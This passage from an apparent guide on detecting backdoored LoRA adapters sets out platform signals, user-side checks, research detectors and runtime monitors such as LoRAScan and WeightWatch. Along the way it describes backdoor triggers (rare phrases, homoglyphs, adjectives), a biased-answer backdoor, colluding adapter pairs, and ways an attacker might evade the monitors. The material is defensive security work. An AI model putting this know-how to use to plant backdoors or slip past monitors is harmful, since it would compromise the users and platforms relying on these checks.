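A platform also has information about where an adapter came from, and checking it takes almost no computing. TokenScanner's flag multiplies the odds that an adapter is backdoored by 8.8. If adapters from accounts less than a week old were ten times as likely to be backdoored as the rest, account age would be a slightly stronger signal than that flag. Nobody has measured how the backdoor rate varies with account age, but a platform could start recording the data now.

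**Uploader identity.** A verified organisation has a reputation to lose, and the platform can hold it responsible. The platform must verify the account, not just the name, as the fake OpenAI privacy filter showed. A long record of clean uploads is weaker evidence, because an attacker can build one deliberately or steal an account that has one.

**Signed files.** The uploader signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the holder of that key and hasn't changed since. If someone without the key replaces the adapter, the signature check fails. A valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, since an attacker can sign a backdoored adapter with their own key.

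If the uploader publishes an adapter's training data, a reviewer could search it for phrases that go with unexpected answers. This would easily expose the repeated citation in Lelle's poisoned set. But an attacker would leave the poisoned examples out of the published data. To detect the omission, the platform would have to retrain the adapter from that data and compare the result with the uploaded adapter, which is practical for a few disputed adapters but not for 100,000.

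All three signals are better for deciding which adapters to examine first than for exempting any from the checks. Exempting trusted accounts would make them more valuable to steal, and sending every newcomer to a reviewer would burden the many honest people uploading their first adapter.

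## What a person downloading an adapter can check

A person downloading an adapter has only one file to check and usually knows what it should do, so checks that need human judgement are practical. The steps below run roughly from quickest to slowest, with times estimated for an adapter of a few tens of megabytes.

| Step | Time | Hardware | Reason to reject or look further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safetensors file | Seconds | Any computer | The uploader offers only a pickle file |
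| Compare the file's hash with the platform's | Seconds | Any computer | The hashes still differ after a second download |
| Read the configuration | Five minutes | Any computer | The base model, rank or trained matrices don't fit the stated purpose |
| Scan the file, if it is a pickle | Seconds to a few minutes | Any computer | The scanner finds an import that has no good explanation |
| Run the same prompts with and without the adapter | About 45 minutes, mostly reading | For a language model with 7 billion weights, a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory | Answers change outside the advertised task |
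| For an image adapter, list the words it responds to most | Seconds for the scan, ten minutes for test pictures | A gaming graphics card | A word that the page doesn't mention changes the picture |

### Before loading the file

The safest option is to download only the weights and the configuration file. The fake OpenAI privacy filter, for example, had malware hidden in a Python script next to the model.

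A matching hash shows that the downloaded file is the same as the one the platform holds. The user should keep that copy and turn off automatic updates, in case the uploader later replaces the file.

The configuration file lists the base model, the rank and the matrices that training changed. The base model should come from its publisher's own account. Some loading programs download whatever base model the configuration names, so an unfamiliar name could make them load a stranger's complete model. A rank of 128 is far more than an adapter needs to sort messages into two groups; Lelle used rank 16, and rank 8 was just as accurate. An image adapter that changes only the text encoder is also unusual, and Rickrolling, one of the attacks Liu and Zhang tested, changes only that part. Honest developers make odd choices too, so an unexpected value is a reason to ask the uploader about it.

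If the adapter exists only as a pickle, the user can run picklescan, ModelScan or ModelAudit on their own computer. *Advanced Usage*, part of Promptfoo's ModelAudit documentation, shows that ModelAudit can also scan a model directly from its Hugging Face address. In its example, ModelAudit scans a 74-byte pickle file and gives a warning for the instruction that calls a function and a critical alert for the import of a function that runs system commands. ModelAudit also reports files whose contents don't match their extension, such as a pickle renamed to look like plain weights, so it's worth running on a supposed safetensors file too. A user who can't explain an alert should look for another adapter instead of trying to work out which scanner is right.

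### The same prompts with and without the adapter

A user can run the same prompts through the base model with and without the adapter and compare the answers. The model should always pick its most likely next token, so that differences come from the adapter, not chance. Fifty prompts with 200-token answers make 20,000 tokens over both runs, which take about 11 minutes to generate at 30 tokens a second and longer to read.

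About half the test prompts should have nothing to do with the adapter's advertised task, because a backdoor can be triggered by an unrelated topic. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into a LoRA that helps Llama-2-7B solve mathematics problems. One made the model mention Amazon when the user asked about OpenAI, and another made it negative about Joe Biden.

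| | Score on mathematics test | Answers about OpenAI that mention Amazon | Positivity of answers about Biden (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.277 | not reported | not reported |
| Clean adapter | 0.302 | 0% | 76 |
| Adapter with the Amazon backdoor | 0.299 | 92.5% | not reported |
| Adapter with the Biden backdoor | 0.293 | not reported | 32 |

A user who tested only mathematics would have seen a useful adapter, but one question about OpenAI would very probably have exposed the first backdoor. Well-known people, companies, products and political subjects are therefore good topics for the 25 off-task prompts.

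This comparison can find a trigger that occurs in ordinary conversation but will almost never find a rare phrase, such as the citation in Lelle's classifier. A user checking a classifier can add Lelle's phrase list, which takes about a minute with a small base model.

### The words an image adapter responds to most

For an image adapter, the user can rank every token by the strength of the adapter's response, as TokenScanner does, and compare the highest-ranked tokens with the advertised activation word. A home computer can do this because the base model's representations of all 49,000 tokens take about 150 megabytes per template.

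The activation word should be near the top, along with its fragments and close relatives. Liu and Zhang note, for example, that "fashion" can also raise the score of "fashionable". For each other word in the top five, the user generates a few pictures with the adapter on and off, using the same random seed. If a word makes the adapter draw something unrelated to its stated purpose, the user should not use the adapter.

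Triggers may not look suspicious. The MasqLoRA attack uses adjectives, so common words are worth testing with a picture too. Rickrolling replaces a letter with a near-identical character from another alphabet, such as a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one. A person reading the list would see an ordinary "o", so the program should also print each character's numerical code.

### Research detectors that an individual can run

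Some of the published detectors come with code, but most still need material that a single user doesn't have.

| Detector | Code | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle's phrase list | The paper names a public GitHub repository | Nothing more for a prompt-injection classifier, since the paper gives thresholds; new phrases and test inputs for other tasks |
| Lelle's norm statistic | Same repository | Clean adapters for the same base model and rank |
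| 20-number check by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | The paper links an anonymised repository | The fitted classifier for the base model, or 500 adapters to fit one |
| TokenScanner, by Liu and Zhang | The paper links none | A program written from the formulas; about 200 benign adapters for a yes-or-no verdict, none for the word ranking |
| *LoRAScan* | The paper links none | A program written from the formulas and 40 ordinary prompts |
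| WeightWatch, a monitor described below | The paper names a public GitHub repository | About 50,000 ordinary conversations |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues publish thresholds of 0.417 for Qwen, 0.389 for Llama and 0.377 for Gemma. A user can't apply these thresholds without the classifier's 20 fitted weights. They also apply only to rank-16 adapters trained at one particular layer, and few downloaded adapters will fit that description. PEFTGuard's classifiers also have to match the base model and the kind of adapter.

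Lelle's phrase list is the only detector that has both code and thresholds and that someone could use without collecting anything, and it only applies to prompt-injection classifiers. People downloading other language adapters will mostly have to rely on comparing prompts and monitoring the adapter while it runs. For image adapters, a programmer could write the word ranking in an afternoon or so, because it is mainly matrix multiplications.

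### Why a user can accept more false alarms

A platform has to review its false alarms, but a user who gets one only has to find another adapter. The user can reject an adapter without proving that it has a backdoor, and the uploader loses one download but no reputation.

Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 adapters is backdoored. The chance that a flagged adapter is backdoored is then about 1 in 1,100, the same as for a platform. With TokenScanner's true positive rate of 96.55% and false positive rate of 10.95%, the chance after a pass is

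(0.0001 × 0.0345) / (0.0001 × 0.0345 + 0.9999 × 0.8905) ≈ 0.0000039, or about 1 in 260,000.

A user who drops a flagged adapter is therefore almost certainly dropping a good one. The policy still takes little time, because the user looks at an average of 1 / 0.8905 ≈ 1.12 adapters to find one that passes. If finding each replacement takes 15 minutes, false alarms add less than two minutes per adapter adopted, and the risk of adopting a backdoored adapter falls by a factor of about 26.

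Even two minutes may not be worth spending. At $50 an hour, the false alarms cost about $1.50 per adopted adapter. The scan lowers the chance of adopting a backdoored adapter by about 0.0096 percentage points, so it is worth running only if a backdoor would do more than about $16,000 of damage. A company that publishes generated pictures without looking at them might lose that much, but a hobbyist wouldn't. If 1 in 100 adapters were backdoored, the break-even damage would be about $160. Since nobody knows the actual rate, the possible damage is the better guide to how much checking to do.

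Users can also combine checks more freely than platforms can. Three independent checks that each flag 10% of benign adapters would together flag 27% of them. A user who rejected every flagged adapter would still need to look at only 1.4 candidates on average to find one that passes.

A user who drops the only adapter for an unusual task may have to train a new one. That can be easier than it sounds, since Lelle trained each classifier on 546 prompts with a desktop computer.

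A user who has to keep a suspect language adapter can try deleting its updates to the MLP matrices. When Liu and colleagues did this to their mathematics adapters, the share of answers about OpenAI that mentioned Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35%, and the positivity score for Biden rose from 32 to 69, close to the clean adapter's 76. The mathematics scores didn't fall. The weakening of the backdoors fits Lelle's finding that much of a backdoor can be in the MLP matrices. But the deletion didn't fully remove the Amazon backdoor, and an attacker who expected the deletion could train the backdoor into the attention matrices alone.

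### Rejecting suspicious prompts during use

A monitor checks each prompt as the adapter runs, so it only has to detect the trigger when somebody uses it, and the trigger doesn't need to be identified in advance.

*LoRAScan* looks for tokens that cause a spike in the output of A. For one pair of matrices and one prompt, let M be the largest activation over all the tokens and ā the average. The spike score is

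s = M × log(1 + M / ā).

If M is 10, the score is about 11 when ā is 5 and about 24 when ā is 1, where one token stands out sharply. The set-up uses 40 ordinary prompts, and the monitor keeps the 5% of matrix pairs whose scores vary least across them. In Lelle's classifiers, that would be about ten of the 196 pairs.

The tests covered 75 backdoored adapters for five language models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The monitor rejected 98.49% of the prompts that contained a trigger when it tracked the steadiest 5% of pairs, compared with 81.24% when it tracked every pair and 54.94% when it tracked a random 5%. On a server with two Nvidia A100 graphics cards, set-up took about 12 seconds per adapter and each prompt took about 30 milliseconds. A home computer would be slower, but the monitor needs only one pass over the prompt.

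It also rejected 3.41% of ordinary prompts. If clean scores had followed a bell curve, the threshold would have rejected about one ordinary prompt in a thousand, so 40 prompts are probably too few to represent normal use. A user who sends 50 prompts a day would see a false rejection on most days. A simple remedy is to send rejected prompts to the base model without the adapter.

The reported tests ran ordinary prompts only through backdoored adapters, so the false rejection rate could differ for adapters without backdoors. For example, an adapter for medical questions has learned to respond strongly to medical words, and those responses may look like spikes next to 40 general prompts. The user can reduce this problem by including prompts from the advertised task in the set-up.

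### Watching the adapter's main directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe WeightWatch, which takes its list of things to monitor from the weights. It monitors the directions in which an update's strongest channels write, because these tend to correspond to the behaviour that training added. WeightWatch then works as follows:

1. Take the 20 strongest output directions from two matrices in each layer, the one that writes the attention block's result and the one that writes the MLP's.
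2. Run ordinary conversations through the model and measure the cosine similarity between each token's activity and each direction.
3. Record the lowest and highest similarity seen for each direction.
4. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The program can also remove the suspicious direction from the model's activity and let the answer continue, which steers the model back towards its normal behaviour.

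Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored LoRAs with five types of trigger, taken from the same benchmark that *LoRAScan* used. For three types, the monitor flagged every prompt containing the trigger before the model began to answer, and for a fourth it flagged 97%. It falsely flagged between 0.20% and 0.42% of ordinary conversations, about a tenth of the other monitor's rate.

The fifth type was much harder to detect. That adapter had several triggers, each of which worked alone, and WeightWatch flagged only 27% of the prompts before the model answered and 67% by the end of the answer. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this was because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges already included the response to them. When they trained another adapter with three invented words as triggers, the figures rose to 53% and 70%. Common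 words therefore explain only part of the weakness, although the comparison is imperfect because the new adapter also produced somewhat incoherent text.

The low false alarm rate requires many set-up prompts. The reasoning is the same as for a threshold set at the highest reference score, except that each direction has both a lowest and a highest value. After n prompts, the false alarm rate for t directions is at most about 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, WeightWatch monitors 40 directions in each of the first 29 layers, or 1,160 in total. With 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 5%, and the measured rate was far lower.

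The false alarm rate is inversely proportional to n, the number of conversations. If it is 0.4% with 45,000 conversations, it would be roughly 18% with 1,000. Running 50,000 conversations of 250 tokens each through a model with 7 billion weights would take about five hours on a good graphics card, under the same assumptions as for the phrase list, and probably longer in practice. The test is practical for a small company that will use one adapter for months, but hardly for someone who wants to try an adapter for an evening.

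The method also can't monitor an adapter that changes neither of the two matrices it reads. Many adapters change only the query and value matrices, so the user would need a modified version of the method for them. Zhong and Raghunathan warn that an attacker could evade the monitor by rearranging a model's internal dimensions. This applies to complete models, because the uploader of a small adapter can't rearrange a base model that the user obtained separately.

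Attackers could also adapt to either monitor. The *LoRAScan* paper mentions that they might train a backdoor with a penalty on activation spikes, but includes no test against such an attack.

### Limiting the damage

The risk depends mainly on who can put text, including a trigger, into the model's input. In a private image generator, only the user types prompts, so a rare trigger may never appear unless the user copies a prompt from a stranger. An assistant that reads incoming email or web pages takes input from anyone, including the attacker.

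An adapter that has passed only the checks above shouldn't have access to passwords, private files or tools that send messages, spend money or run commands. If it writes code, a person should read the code before running it, because a backdoor may insert a security flaw only in certain situations. The adapter also shouldn't make a security decision alone. Someone who relies on a downloaded prompt-injection classifier, for example, could run a second classifier from an unrelated source and block any message that either one rejects. An attacker would then need to get past both, but more legitimate messages would also be blocked.

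### Adapters that are harmless separately

Users often load several adapters together, for example one for a character and another for a drawing style. Checking each one separately doesn't show what they do in combination.

*LoRango* (2026) demonstrates an attack that uses pairs of image adapters. Each adapter works as advertised alone or with ordinary adapters, but when the user loads both, the model produces an image the attacker chose. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with SDXL and 97.9% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% for single adapters. The prompt contains no trigger because loading the second adapter activates the attack.

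*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where merging a particular set of adapters makes the model behave harmfully. Spreading the behaviour across three adapters made each one look more harmless on its own.

A user knows which adapters they intend to load together and needs to test only that combination. A platform can't test every combination. A hub with 100,000 adapters has about five billion pairs, and testing them all at 0.4 seconds per pair would take one machine about 63 years.

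The test is also fairly easy because the harmful behaviour appears without a secret trigger word. If an attack succeeds 98% of the time, a few pictures generated from ordinary prompts would almost certainly reveal it, provided that the attacker's picture is visibly wrong. For a language model, the user can repeat the prompt comparison with all the adapters loaded and add some requests that the base model refuses. If the combination answers them, at least one of the adapters has weakened the refusals.

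Both monitors are probably less useful here, because they learn what is normal from prompts run through the loaded model. If the user sets them up with all the adapters loaded, the harmful behaviour is already present for every prompt and becomes part of the normal range. Setting them up for each adapter separately would avoid this, but the thresholds might then reject many ordinary prompts once the adapters run together.

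The user has to repeat the test after adding an adapter or replacing one with a new version. A merged adapter from a public hub also needs testing, although it is only one file to check. *LoRATK* describes a merging attack, so the original adapter's good reputation doesn't carry over to the merged copy.
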